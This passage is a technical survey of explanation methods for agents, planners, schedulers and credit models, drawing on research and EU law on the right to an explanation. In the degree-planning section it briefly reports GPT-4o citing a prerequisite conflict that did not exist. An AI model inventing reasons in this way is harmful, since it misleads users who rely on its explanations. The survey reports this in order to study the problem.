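When an action is one of several ways to achieve a goal, the pattern goes up another level. It gives "I cycle to the shop because I want to buy ingredients", since "because I want to go to the shop" is useless. Winikoff's algorithm avoids the same problem by skipping goals that only offer a choice. For the coffee agent, the pattern gives "I had my own card and I wanted kitchen coffee". This is much shorter than a list of six factors, but it is the same for every foil and doesn't explain why the agent didn't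 use the colleague's card.

The fixed patterns also leave out preferences, which people seem to value. In a survey by Winikoff and colleagues, 109 people ranked five explanations of an agent's choice of coffee. They ranked explanations that combined preferences with beliefs, and explanations that gave only specific preferences ("better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop"), above the pattern of one goal and its enabling belief. Winikoff and Sidorenko also found evidence in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* that single-factor explanations are too short. These findings are about which explanations people like and do not show which ones help someone predict the agent.

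### Comparing two plans in the log

Winikoff's answers give the conditions that mattered but not what made them true or false. Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan*, look for the event that ruled out the foil. They picture the real history and the hypothetical one as sharing a beginning and then separating. Their method does not simulate the hypothetical history. It compares two plans from the agent's program and then searches the log, in four steps:

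1. Find the plan that produced the outcome.
2. Find the plans that contain the foil as a step. If there are several, take the one whose trigger and conditions are most similar to those of the real plan.
3. List the conditions that the foil's plan requires and the real plan does not.
4. For each of these, search back through the log for the last event that made it false before the agent selected the real plan.

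If *Pre* stands for a plan's trigger together with its conditions, the third step is a set difference:

$$\Delta = \text{Pre}(\text{foil's plan}) \setminus \text{Pre}(\text{real plan})$$

In the main example, a household robot orders beer online, and the user asks why it did not get one from the fridge. Both plans require the robot to be at the fridge, but only the fridge plan requires beer to be in it. The log shows that the robot believed there was beer in the fridge until it got there, when it removed that belief. The explanation is that the fridge had no beer, and it includes when the robot noticed. The fridge plan also requires that the robot is not already holding a beer. That condition held, so the log contains no event that made it false, and the explanation leaves it out.

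Winikoff's algorithm would also report that there was no beer in the fridge, and Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge that the two methods often reach similar conclusions. The methods differ when the foil was possible. For the coffee agent, using the colleague's card has only one condition that using its own card does not: a colleague must be available. A colleague was available, so Ex-Plan finds no event to explain the choice, while Winikoff's algorithm at least reports a preference. Davies and Esfandiari recognise Ex-Plan's limit and suggest that the agent also log why it selected one applicable plan over another.

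The missing condition can also do little more than restate the action. In another of Davies and Esfandiari's examples, a car turns left at a junction instead of right, and the condition is that its chosen route was no longer to the right. The useful reason is a report of heavy traffic earlier in the log. Ex-Plan can extend its answer back towards such causes only if the log links each event to the plan that led to it. They tried their method on three small programs and did not test the explanations on users.

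### What the programmer must supply

All three approaches need goals or plans with meaningful names. The fixed patterns need little more than a tree with conditions. Winikoff's algorithm also needs the type of each goal, the pre- and post-conditions of the actions, and a record of which conditions held when the agent made each choice. Ex-Plan needs a detailed log of every change to the agent's beliefs and goals, every plan it selected and every action it took, but it doesn't need a separate tree.

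Preferences are the weakest part of Winikoff's answers, because the algorithm infers them from the choice. If the agent chose one available option over another, the answer includes a preference for the first, even if the agent picked at random. In the original coffee story, the drinker cares most about quality, so an agent with those priorities and enough money should go to the shop when Ann is out. If a fault sent it to the kitchen, the algorithm would still report a preference for kitchen coffee. Winikoff and colleagues can give a better reason when the programmer has labelled each option with its quality, cost and distance and ranked these by importance. The answer can then be that shop coffee has the best quality and quality matters most. In their tree, the three sources of coffee have such labels but the two cards do not, so the answer can't give a reason for preferring the agent's own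 card.

The answer also depends on the type of choice. The programmer could write the delivery robot's two rules as a free choice between charging and delivering, or as an ordered choice with charging first. With a free choice, the answer to "why did you charge instead of delivering?" includes a preference for charging, which stands in for the ranking of the rules. An ordered choice describes the program more accurately, but the algorithm reports no preferences for ordered choices. The answer is then only that the battery was low, which the customer with the undelivered parcel found insufficient.

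Some foils are not in the tree. If someone asks why the coffee agent did not make tea, the true answer is that it has no plan for making tea, but neither Winikoff's algorithm nor Ex-Plan is designed to give that answer. Other questions, such as "Why did you get the card before going to the kitchen?", are about the order of actions the agent took rather than an alternative action. The 2026 algorithm has no factor for order, although the earlier version could answer that the agent needed the card to get coffee later. A question may also compare two times. Jasinski (2022), in *Geração de Explicações Contrastivas para Seleção de Objetivos em Agentes BDI*, handles such questions about goals, for example why a cleaning agent was not pursuing the goal of replacing its mop at one moment but was later. This method produces a set of possible explanations but does not specify which of them to give the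 user.

The most serious problem is a tree that doesn't match the running code. Suppose a programmer deletes the option of using a colleague's card but forgets to remove it from the tree. The agent now has only one way to get a card, yet the explanation still includes a preference for using its own card. Watching the agent will not always reveal a mismatch, because two trees can produce the same behaviour but different explanations, as Harbers and colleagues show. If the agent runs on the tree, the tree's structure helps produce the action, but if someone drew the tree separately, either of two such trees could fit everything the agent has done.

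Ex-Plan reduces this risk by taking the plans from the log, which records them as the agent loads them. It assumes the plans do not change afterwards. It can also miss beliefs the agent derives from other beliefs, because some agent platforms do not log these as separate events.

If an agent has no readable plans, the tree has to come from outside the agent. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) describes a method for estimating, from observed behaviour, how likely an agent is to fulfil a proposed goal from its current situation. The method can produce the explanation that a self-driving car stopped because it had "a high intention to avoid collisions". A high value may mean that the car's choices favour avoiding collisions, or only that collisions were easy to avoid on that road, and Montese is working on separating the two. Either way, the goal is a researcher's hypothesis about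 the car, whereas the coffee agent's goal is part of its program.

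## Forcing the alternative and comparing the results

Planners and schedulers often search for the best complete plan instead of making each choice separately. The parts of the plan depend on each other, so one nurse may work on Tuesday because another has Friday off. A derivation tree can show that a roster obeys the rules, but not why it was chosen over thousands of others that may obey them too. To explain why a plan leaves out some alternative, an explainer can force the alternative into the plan, solve the problem again and report what got worse.

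The problem consists of constraints, which every plan must satisfy, and a cost to keep as low as possible. The explainer adds the foil as one more constraint and compares the lowest cost with and without it:

$$\text{price of the foil} = \min_{x \text{ satisfies } C,\,Q} f(x) \;-\; \min_{x \text{ satisfies } C} f(x)$$

Here *f(x)* is the cost of plan *x*, *C* is the original set of constraints and *Q* is the foil. An extra constraint can only remove plans, so the difference in cost is never negative if both searches find the true minimum. If no plan satisfies both *C* and *Q*, the foil is impossible.

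A scheduler chooses by cost, unlike the delivery robot, which only follows its rules. The cost of an alternative can therefore be part of the reason for the scheduler's choice.

### A scheduler that pays for broken norms

Merhout and Inclezan use this method to explain hospital rosters. They wrote their scheduler in answer set programming. Some of the scheduler's rules let the solver choose whether to assign each nurse to each shift. Hard constraints rule out unacceptable rosters, such as one that leaves a shift with nobody on it. Weak constraints add a penalty when a roster violates them, and the solver looks for the roster with the lowest total penalty.

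The hospital's norms are weak constraints, so the scheduler can break them but incurs a penalty each time. The penalty for an understaffed shift is 5 plus the number of missing nurses. If a night shift needs three nurses and has one, the penalty is 5 + 2 = 7. Ignoring a nurse's preference adds a penalty of 3, and so does giving a nurse two days off that are not consecutive.

Merhout and Inclezan gave understaffing a higher penalty than ignoring a preference because understaffing threatens the running of the hospital. However, penalties add up, so the scheduler will leave a shift one nurse short, for a penalty of 6, instead of ignoring three preferences, for a penalty of 9. The explanations list the broken norms but not their penalties, so a manager could not discover this from them.

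### Zelda's day off

The question in the first example, built from a template, is why the scheduler gave Zelda 3 February 2024 off. The program turns this into a constraint that forbids the day off and runs the solver again. The new roster has a penalty of 3, labelled with the norm that Zelda's first weekly day off should be a Saturday (3 February was a Saturday). Each norm has a prepared English text, which the program inserts into a sentence pattern. The answer is that without this day off "all possible schedules would violate policies", including the one about Zelda's Saturdays.

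This answer is correct and can be checked by hand. The scheduler gives a nurse the same weekdays off every week, so forbidding one Saturday forbids them all, and no roster can then satisfy Zelda's preference. The original roster broke no norms, so this one unavoidable penalty makes every alternative worse. *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) shortens an explanation in the same way. In its example, the original choice has a total cost of 2, and a single constraint gives the alternative a cost of at least 3, so the explanation can leave out the other constraints.

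### Howard's missing day shift

The second question is why Howard did not get the day shift on 8 February, when he worked the evening. Howard has no recorded preferences. The program adds a constraint that he must work the day shift, but this time the solver has to work out how every other nurse's preferences might fit around him. The program stops the solver after five seconds, before it finishes, and treats the latest roster as optimal. In that roster Yanni, who prefers days, works the night shift, which adds a penalty of 3. The answer repeats that all possible schedules would violate norms and gives Yanni's preference as an example. A note adds that other schedules may violate different norms.

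The search did not establish that every roster with Howard on the day shift breaks a norm. It found one such roster with a penalty of 3, which shows only that the lowest possible penalty is at most 3. The program stopped the solver before it had ruled out a penalty of zero. Howard might have moved without a penalty if the evening shift had a nurse to spare, or if a colleague with no preferences could have covered it. The note doesn't correct the mistake, because it allows for rosters that break other norms but not for one that breaks none.

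A correct answer could be: "I found a schedule with Howard on the day shift, but it gives Yanni a night shift, and Yanni prefers days. I stopped searching after five seconds, so there may be a schedule that breaks no norms."

### When the alternative is just as good

The program could also have asked the solver a narrower question: is there any roster with Howard on the day shift that costs no more than the original? Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, take this approach. They look for any plan that satisfies

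$$f(x) \le f^*, \quad C, \quad Q$$

where *f\** is the cost of the original plan. If such a plan exists, the alternative is equally good. If the solver proves that there is none, it extracts a minimal conflict, which is a set of constraints that cannot all hold together but could if any one of them were dropped. When this set does not include the cost limit, the foil is impossible. When it does, Lera-Leri and colleagues conclude that the foil is possible but worse. That conclusion needs one more check, because a problem can have several minimal conflicts, and another might not involve cost.

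In their example, the recommended plan for a six-semester degree starting in autumn has Programming Fundamentals in semester 2. A student asks why it is not in semester 4. A compulsory operating systems course runs only in autumn and requires one of two spring-only courses, both of which require Programming Fundamentals. If the student took Programming Fundamentals in semester 4, the spring course would fall in semester 6, leaving no autumn semester for operating systems. Semester 3 works, and the resulting plan is as good as the recommended one.

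If a student asks "why not semester 3?", the correct answer is that semester 3 would have been just as good. When Lera-Leri and colleagues gave GPT-4o the plan and the data and asked it this question, its answer cited a prerequisite conflict that didn't exist. Newer models may not make this error, but a why-not question always implies that there was a reason, so it is safer to force the alternative and compare the results before a language model writes the answer.

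| Result of solving again | What the answer can say |
|---|---|
| Proof that no plan contains the foil | It was impossible, because these constraints conflict |
| Proof that every plan with the foil costs more | It was possible, but the best version breaks these norms |
| A plan with the foil at the same cost | It would have been just as good |
| A plan with the foil at a lower cost | It would have been better, and here is the new plan |
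| Search stopped at a more expensive plan | Here is one version and its cost, but there may be a cheaper one |
| Search stopped with no plan | It is not known whether this was possible |

### Why solve again at all

*Why Not?* (Khan, 2026) compares two ways to explain why an order was left out of a satellite's schedule for taking images and sending them to a ground station. The simpler method inspects the finished schedule for whatever seems to block the order. The solver-based method tries to force the order into the schedule. If that is impossible, it reports a minimal conflict. Otherwise, it reports which orders would have to be dropped and how much value the schedule would lose.

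In the test case, the scheduler accepted one of ten orders and rejected two because they would have displaced more valuable ones. The other seven were impossible. For two of these seven, the simpler method listed both a missing ground-station contact and full storage as causes, although full storage alone would have blocked them. An operator who paid for an extra contact would still have been unable to schedule either order.

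Three other orders could have used either of two types of satellite, but one type had no contact and the other had too little storage. The simpler method reported only the missing contact. Its advice would have worked, since fixing either problem was enough, but it omitted the option of adding storage. Khan built this single case to bring out such differences, so it shows that these errors can happen but not how common they are.

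### What 12 people made of the rosters

Merhout and Inclezan showed both nurse explanations to 12 people. For each explanation, nine said it made sense straight away. Three had to reread Howard's. Two had to reread Zelda's, and one said it did not make sense. Five people wanted more information about Howard, and three wanted more about Zelda. One wrote that the explanation should give all the reasons instead of the note at the end.

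The survey suggests that most people can follow the sentences. It can't show that these explanations work better than others, or better than none, because everyone saw the same two. Even if the 12 participants had been a random sample, a result of nine would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 43 to 95 percent. The number of people who wanted more information differed by only two between the examples. Participants also couldn't check the answers, and the unproven explanation got the same 75 percent as the correct one.

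### Showing the user the other plan

Krarup and colleagues also turn the foil into a constraint, but they answer by showing the new plan next to the old one. In their example, the robots Tom and Jerry move two pallets around a warehouse. The original plan takes 20 minutes, and Jerry carries both pallets. A user asks why Tom, who passes the second pallet early on, does not load it. The program adds "Tom has loaded this pallet" to the goals, so any standard planner has to include that action. The new plan takes 23.5 minutes.

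The comparison shows how much worse the foil makes the plan, but the user has to work out why. Sometimes this is easy. When a user asks why Tom sets up a shelf so early, the program makes a new plan that delays the job by at least eight minutes. In that plan, Tom is still at the shelf when Jerry needs to reach it, and the delivery finishes 7.5 minutes later.

Twenty people tried the system on the warehouse plan. Ten saw the costs and the differences between plans highlighted, and ten saw only the two plans side by side. The median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5 in the first group and 3 in the second. This suggests that the highlighting improved satisfaction, but both groups received alternative plans, so the comparison doesn't test whether seeing an alternative plan helps. Some people in the first group still wanted the logic behind each decision, or an explanation written as a sentence.

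### Justifying an action by the rules the alternative would break

Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, combine an alternative course of action with an answer in words. Their robot goes shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but it can afford only one of them. It has a norm against leaving with anything it has not paid for, and a weaker norm to leave with everything the person wants. It buys the glasses. Its answers depend on how the foil turns out:

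- **"Why didn't you buy anything?"** The premise is false, so the robot replies that it bought the glasses.
- **"Why didn't you buy everything?"** That was impossible.
- **"Why did you buy the glasses?"** It could have avoided this without breaking more important rules. If asked how, it describes buying the watch.
- **"Why did you not leave the store while holding everything?"** It could have, but that would have broken more important rules. If asked further, it explains that leaving with unpaid glasses is worse than leaving without the watch.

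The robot can give the third answer because its method separates equally good alternatives from worse ones. The method also ranks norms differently from the nurse scheduler. Norms on the same level can trade off against each other, but no number of satisfied wishes can justify a theft, because the norm against theft is on a higher level. A similar ranking in the nurse scheduler would stop nurses' preferences from outweighing a missing nurse.

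Kasenberg and colleagues tested the dialogues on 89 people and compared them with two other versions. One gave bare verdicts such as "The alternative was impossible", and the other stated the norms in stilted, near-logical English. People rated the full version as easier to understand than either, and felt they better understood how the robot makes decisions. They also trusted it more than the stilted version, but not significantly more than the bare verdicts (p = 0.06). This study is better evidence than the nurse survey because it has comparison groups. However, all the measures were people's own ratings, and nobody had to predict what the robot would do next.

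Krarup and colleagues object that this approach accepts only questions of the form "why A?", with "not A" as the foil. Someone who wants to know why the robot bought the glasses rather than the watch has to ask follow-up questions.

### Foils that match many plans

A foil usually describes only part of a plan, and the planner fills in the rest. If a user asks why Tom did not set up shelf 4, the planner adds that task and leaves the rest of the plan mostly unchanged. The new plan takes three minutes longer, but the shelf serves no purpose in it. The user presumably had some use for the shelf in mind, but learns only that setting it up without using it takes extra time.

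Krarup and colleagues developed a stricter constraint for this case that requires the added action to contribute to a goal, but they have not extended it to all their question types. Users can also add constraints one at a time until the plan matches what they had in mind. The people who saw the highlighted comparisons asked 5.1 questions on average.

Howard's question has the same gap, since it does not specify who would take his evening shift. The solver happened to find a roster that moves Yanni to nights. If the manager had a different swap in mind, that answer does not address it.

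For a fair comparison, the solver should find the best plan that contains the foil. If it returns a poor one, the alternative looks worse than it is, and the user may accept the original for a bad reason. The original plan can also be poor. When Krarup and colleagues added randomly generated constraints to standard planning problems, some of the new plans were better than the originals, and one was a third shorter. When a user's suggestion leads to a better plan, any justification of the original would be wrong.

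### How long the answer takes

Solving a problem again can take as long as solving it the first time, or longer. In the experiment with random constraints, the median extra time was under four seconds for every problem, but the planner failed to answer 86 of 840 questions within time limits of three to six minutes. In 30 of those failures, the question barred the planner from using an action in its original plan. Some of those actions may have been necessary, but the planner could not prove it, so it could have reported only that it had found no plan.

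The time needed to find a minimal conflict varies just as much. In the degree-planning problem, most took about a hundredth of a second. Khan's method took less than 15 seconds on batches of 25 to 50 satellite orders but 14 minutes on 200, because it removes the constraints one at a time and runs the solver after each removal. A developer can shorten the wait by setting a time limit, as Merhout and Inclezan did, provided the answer includes a note that the search was incomplete.

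### When the user and the planner disagree about the facts

Solving again uses the planner's model, which may differ from the user's. Suppose a delivery robot plans a long route because a bridge is closed, but the customer believes the bridge is open. Forcing the plan to use the bridge shows that the short route is impossible. The minimal conflict may include the closed bridge, along with several constraints the customer already knows.

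Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat explanation as a way of closing such gaps. The system compares its model with the user's and looks for the smallest change to the user's model that would make its plan the best one there too. It tells the customer that the bridge is closed, but not that they are also wrong about the robot's top speed, if correcting this would not change which route is best. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), several changes can tie for smallest, and users value some of them more than others.

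This method can show users what they were missing even if they don't name a foil, but it requires a model of what each user believes. A hospital scheduler has no obvious way to get such a model for each manager. Krarup and colleagues avoid the problem by letting users express their expectations as constraints. They also object that reconciliation assumes optimal plans, which planners often can't guarantee when a problem involves time and quantities.

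Sometimes the user's model is the correct one. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) formalises this case by treating the user's knowledge as the truth and identifying what the agent lacks. In one example, a robot drops an object and doesn't realise that it has broken, because it doesn't know the object is glass. The user can supply that fact or suggest that the robot check the material first. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) considers more broadly how changing the starting situation, the available actions or the goals would give some or all plans a property the user wants.

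Howard's manager may be in the same position as Belle's user. If Howard has always preferred day shifts but nobody entered this in the system, even a completed search would compare rosters without counting his preference. No explanation of the old roster would reveal that the preference was missing, and the manager would need to add it and run the scheduler again.

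## Finding what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation changes the facts behind the decision, whereas forcing an alternative changes the plan. The explainer can find a counterfactual by altering the inputs and seeing what the agent decides. This doesn't require reading the agent's rules, so it also works on learned models that contain no readable rules.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, set out the version of counterfactual explanation that much later work builds on. It was meant for people such as refused loan applicants, who may want to understand the decision, contest it or get a different one next time. Describing a model's inner workings rarely helps them. One of the paper's test models had 941 weights, the numbers a model learns in training, even though it had only three inputs.

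### The smallest change to the input

The method searches for the input closest to the real one that would get the wanted result:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

- *x* is the real input, such as an applicant's income and debt.
- *x′* is the altered input. "Arg min" means that the answer is the *x′* that makes the total as small as possible.
- *f* is the model, which stays fixed, and *f(x′)* is its score for the altered input.
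- *y′* is the wanted score. The squared difference measures how far the altered input misses it.
- *d(x, x′)* is the distance between the real and altered inputs.
- *λ* is the weight on reaching the wanted score. In practice, the search finds the best *x′* for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the score is close enough.

The search adjusts the data while holding the model's weights fixed, the reverse of training, so the same optimisation software can do both. The search can get stuck at an answer that is only the best among those nearby, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

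### A refused loan

Suppose a lender scores applicants by the rule

$$\text{score} = 0.5 \times \text{income} - \text{debt}$$

with both amounts in thousands, and approves anyone who scores at least 10. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 8 scores 15 − 8 = 7, and the lender refuses the loan. An income of 36 would have given 18 − 8 = 10, and a debt of 5 would have given 15 − 5 = 10. Either change would have led to approval, so which is smaller?

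| Change | Distance in raw units | Typical spread among applicants | Distance divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from 30 to 36 | 6 | 10 | 0.6 |
| Debt from 8 to 5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

The debt change is smaller in raw units, but the income change is smaller after scaling each amount by how much it typically varies. The applicant and the lender's rule are the same in both cases, so the explanation the applicant receives depends only on the distance measure.

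The result in this example also depends on λ. In raw units with λ at 0.1, the search leaves the debt at 8, because any change adds more to the distance than it takes off the penalty for missing the target score. With λ at 10, the search cuts the debt to 5.05, but the resulting score of 9.95 is still just below the 10 needed for approval. A lender should therefore run the altered application through the model before sending anyone the explanation.

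### Scaling by spread

Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance as a first choice:

$$d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

For each input *k*, the distance measure divides the size of the change by the input's median absolute deviation (MAD), then adds up the results. The MAD is the median of the values' distances from their own median. If five applicants have debts of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 30, the median is 8, the distances from it are 4, 2, 0, 2 and 22, and the MAD is 2. The debt of 30 has little effect on the MAD but would greatly increase the standard deviation.

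"Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" tests different distances on a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. The model predicted a below-average result for one student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With unscaled squared distances, the student would have needed a grade average of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6 for an average prediction, but American grade averages normally stop at 4. With the distance scaled by median absolute deviation (MAD), the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9, which is possible.

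Scaling therefore fixes an obvious fault, but it doesn't make the distance objective. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that two lenders with different customers can scale the same inputs differently. If debts in the loan example had a typical spread of 6 instead of 2, the debt change would count as 0.5, less than the income change. The applicant would then get different advice because of other people's debts. Barocas and colleagues think it would be better to measure how much money, effort or time a change takes, but this differs from person to person. Someone with savings might repay 3,000 tomorrow, while a pensioner may have no way to raise their income.

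### Few, plausible and possible changes

An explanation that alters twenty inputs is hard to use. Adding up absolute differences, as the MAD formula does, tends to concentrate the change in a few inputs, while squared distances tend to spread it across more of them. In the loan example, minimizing unscaled squared distance changes two inputs slightly, giving an income of 31.2 and a debt of 5.6, although changing one would be enough.

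The altered case should also be one that could exist. In the law school data, race was coded as 0 or 1, but the first searches returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4, so Wachter and colleagues then allowed only the two real codes. For a diabetes model, they kept every input within the range found in the training data. Images are harder to handle because the smallest change that makes a model relabel a photograph can be barely visible to people, which explains little. Researchers who attack image models use almost the same calculation to cause errors.

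When an explanation is meant as advice, the person must also be able to make the change. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) analysed people's ratings of such explanations and found that feasibility was one of the two strongest predictors of satisfaction. Barring the search from changing inputs such as age or race helps keep the advice feasible, but it can hide what someone contesting a decision needs. When Wachter and colleagues allowed only real codes for race, the answers for both black students in their examples included changing their race to white, which was evidence that the model used race against them. An explanation that left out race would not have shown that race was irrelevant, because an explanation covers only some of the inputs the decision depends on. A lender may therefore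 need one search for advice and another, with no barred inputs, for checking fairness.

Giving several different answers can help when the explainer doesn't know what someone can change. The loan applicant could receive both the income answer and the debt answer and choose between them.

### When one change moves another

Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual with all the other inputs held constant, but real actions often change several inputs at once. Suppose the applicant takes a job that pays 36 and borrows 4 to buy the car needed to get there. The score is now 18 − 12 = 6, lower than before. With the car loan, the applicant would need an income of 44 to be approved.

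Barocas and colleagues describe a similar case in which a lender considers income and length of employment. Someone who changes jobs to earn more resets their length of employment to zero and may still be refused. Someone who stays in their job and waits for a raise improves on both, so they need a smaller raise than the explanation specified. Neither applicant can foresee this if the explanation leaves out length of employment. Good advice may therefore have to include what the applicant should keep the same.

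Working out such effects requires a causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others. Wachter and colleagues deliberately avoid using one because accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to the public. They also argue that people can use counterfactuals to check their data for errors. The assumption of independent inputs is reasonable for that purpose. For example, if the lender recorded an income of 30 by mistake, correcting it to 36 does not give the applicant a car loan.

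This defence works for statements about the application form. "With 36 in the income box and nothing else changed, the model would have approved you" is true whatever happens in the job market. The defence doesn't extend to "Earn 36 and we will approve you", which is a prediction about the applicant's life that the formula doesn't support.

A change in the right direction can still fail if it goes too far. In another of Barocas and colleagues' examples, a model might favour people who have spent two to four years in their job but not those who have spent five or more, so an applicant who waits too long would miss the favoured range.

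### How much an answer can guarantee

In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) list nine desirable properties for methods of this kind and prove that no method can have them all. In their example, a program decides where to take a friend. It chooses the beach on hot days. It chooses the mountains if the weather is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and the friend likes skiing. Otherwise, it chooses the cinema.

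On a freezing day, you and a friend who likes reading go to the cinema. "Had your friend liked skiing, you would have gone to the mountains" is correct, but only in freezing weather, since on a mild day you would go to the cinema even with a skier. "Had it been hot, you would not have gone to the cinema" holds whatever the friend likes. This second kind of answer is safer, but it isn't always available. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can always give an answer while using only values that differ from the real ones and guaranteeing that those values work whatever the other inputs are. In the loan example, no income is high enough for every possible debt.

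They also distinguish answers that name a new value from answers that name a present value the decision depends on. On a mild day with a friend who likes climbing, the program chooses the mountains, and any other weather would have changed that choice. On the freezing day with the friend who likes reading, there is no answer of the second kind, because some other kinds of weather and some other hobbies would still lead to the cinema.

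Amgoud and Cooper identify five types of counterfactual explanation and find that nearly all existing methods produce the same type. An explanation of this type gives a new value that would change the decision as long as everything else stays the same. That condition can easily fail, as in the car loan example.

### Agents that act over time

A loan decision happens once, whereas an agent acts repeatedly, and its situation results from what it and others did before. Suppose the delivery robot goes to the charger at 9:02 with its battery at 15 percent. The smallest change to its input that would have led it to deliver instead is a battery at 20 percent at that moment, but no action could have raised the charge that much in an instant.

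Belle deals with this by making the counterfactual a plan. If one sequence of actions ends with the lender refusing the loan, the explanation is a nearby sequence that ends with approval. For example, the applicant might repay 3,000 and then apply. This answer includes the order of the steps, which a list of changed inputs leaves out. It still needs a measure of how close two plans are. Belle develops the logic and suggests adapting existing planning algorithms to do the search.

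Gajcin (2025), in *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, adapts the search to agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. Her method, RACCER, looks for a situation that the agent could reach and in which it would have chosen the foil. The distance to a situation depends on how many actions it takes to get there and how likely those actions are to work, so a situation one unreliable action away may take longer to reach, on average, than one several reliable actions away.

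One version of RACCER builds a tree of possible situations, starting from the current one. In each round, it picks a promising branch, tries every possible action from its end, and adds the situations that could result. It then scores the new situations and passes the scores back up the tree to guide the next round. Two other versions use evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly vary and select candidate answers.

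A reachable situation can be one that the agent can still get to, or one that it would be in now if it had acted differently or had better luck. The robot could answer that it will deliver once it has charged to 20 percent, or that it would have delivered at 9:02 if it had charged for longer overnight. The first answer is useful to the waiting customer, and the second is useful to the operator who sets the charging routine.

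Gajcin tested RACCER on four simulated tasks, including highway driving and running a farm, and found that its explanations were more realistic and more diverse than those of earlier methods. In a simulated bike-sharing system they were again more realistic, but the large number of possible actions caused problems for the method. Methods that search ahead are prone to this because the number of action sequences grows so quickly. With 10 possible actions at each step, there are 100,000 sequences of five actions, and with 100 there are 10 billion.

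### Who chooses among the true answers

The refused applicant has many more than two ways to reach a score of 10. An income of 32 with a debt of 6 would work, and so would any other pair on the line where the score is 10. All of these answers are true, so checking that an explanation is true doesn't show whether the lender picked a convenient one.

Barocas and colleagues give the example of a lender that offers loans at different interest rates. The lender has to choose which loan to explain how to qualify for, and it could choose the one that earns it the most. An applicant who learns how to qualify for an expensive loan may not realise that a different change would have qualified them for a cheaper one.

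Even an honest lender has to choose between explaining what counted most against an applicant and finding the easiest change that would have led to approval. American credit law requires lenders to give the specific reasons for a refusal, in practice no more than four. One officially suggested method compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose these people have an average income of 32 and an average debt of 6. The applicant is 1 point behind them on income and 2 points behind on debt, so debt is the main reason for the refusal. The scaled counterfactual search selects income instead, because the distance measure treats that change as easiest. If the biggest factor is something the applicant can't change, a search for easy changes may leave it out.

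Giving more answers limits the lender's power to choose, but it also reveals more of the model. In the loan example, anyone who knows that the line between approval and refusal is straight can draw all of it from two answers. Lenders who want to keep their models secret therefore have a reason to give few answers. To tailor a single answer to the applicant, the lender would need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans, which most people would not want to share.

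### Advice that expires

Lenders regularly retrain their models, for instance after a recession. Suppose the applicant spends a year raising their income to 36, while the lender raises the pass mark to 12. The applicant now scores 10 and is refused again. The original explanation accurately described the first decision but turned out to be bad advice.

Wachter and colleagues argue that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the recommended changes gets the loan even if the model has changed. Barocas and colleagues report this proposal without endorsing it. A promise would protect people who act on the advice, but it could also oblige a lender to make loans that it has good reason to think will fail. A promise with an end date would split the risk between lender and applicant, and applicants would know how long they had to make the changes.

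### What European law requires

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues wrote that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no legally binding right to an explanation. That reading is no longer safe after the EU Court of Justice's ruling of 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy. The assessment company later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good.

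The Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people in her position a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The right applies to decisions that are fully automated and significantly affect a person. The explanation must let the person understand which of their data the system used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. An explanation is still required when the system is complex.

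The ruling allows counterfactual explanations but doesn't require companies to give them. Under the ruling, the Austrian court that referred the case "could" find it sufficiently clear to tell the woman to what extent different data would have led to a different result. The ruling doesn't establish that any single counterfactual would be enough. An applicant told only that an income of 36 would have brought approval, for example, doesn't learn that the lender also used their debt.

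If a company considers part of the explanation a trade secret, it must give that part to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law cannot set a general rule excluding access to trade secrets. Changes to the GDPR are under discussion. They are not yet law, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a law firm's summary of the AI legislation adopted in July 2026.

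Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a separate right, which covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one also covers decisions that are not fully automated. It does not mention counterfactuals, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

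Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the act's general starting date. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed other parts of the act but did not amend this article. Its practical effect is less certain because the rules for classifying these systems as high-risk were postponed until 2 December 2027. The amended act also exempts high-risk systems already in use before that date unless their design changes significantly, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. A bank with an older credit-scoring system could therefore argue that Article 86 does not yet apply to it, but the GDPR right already covers its fully automated refusals.

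## Building a causal model of an agent that learns or faces chance

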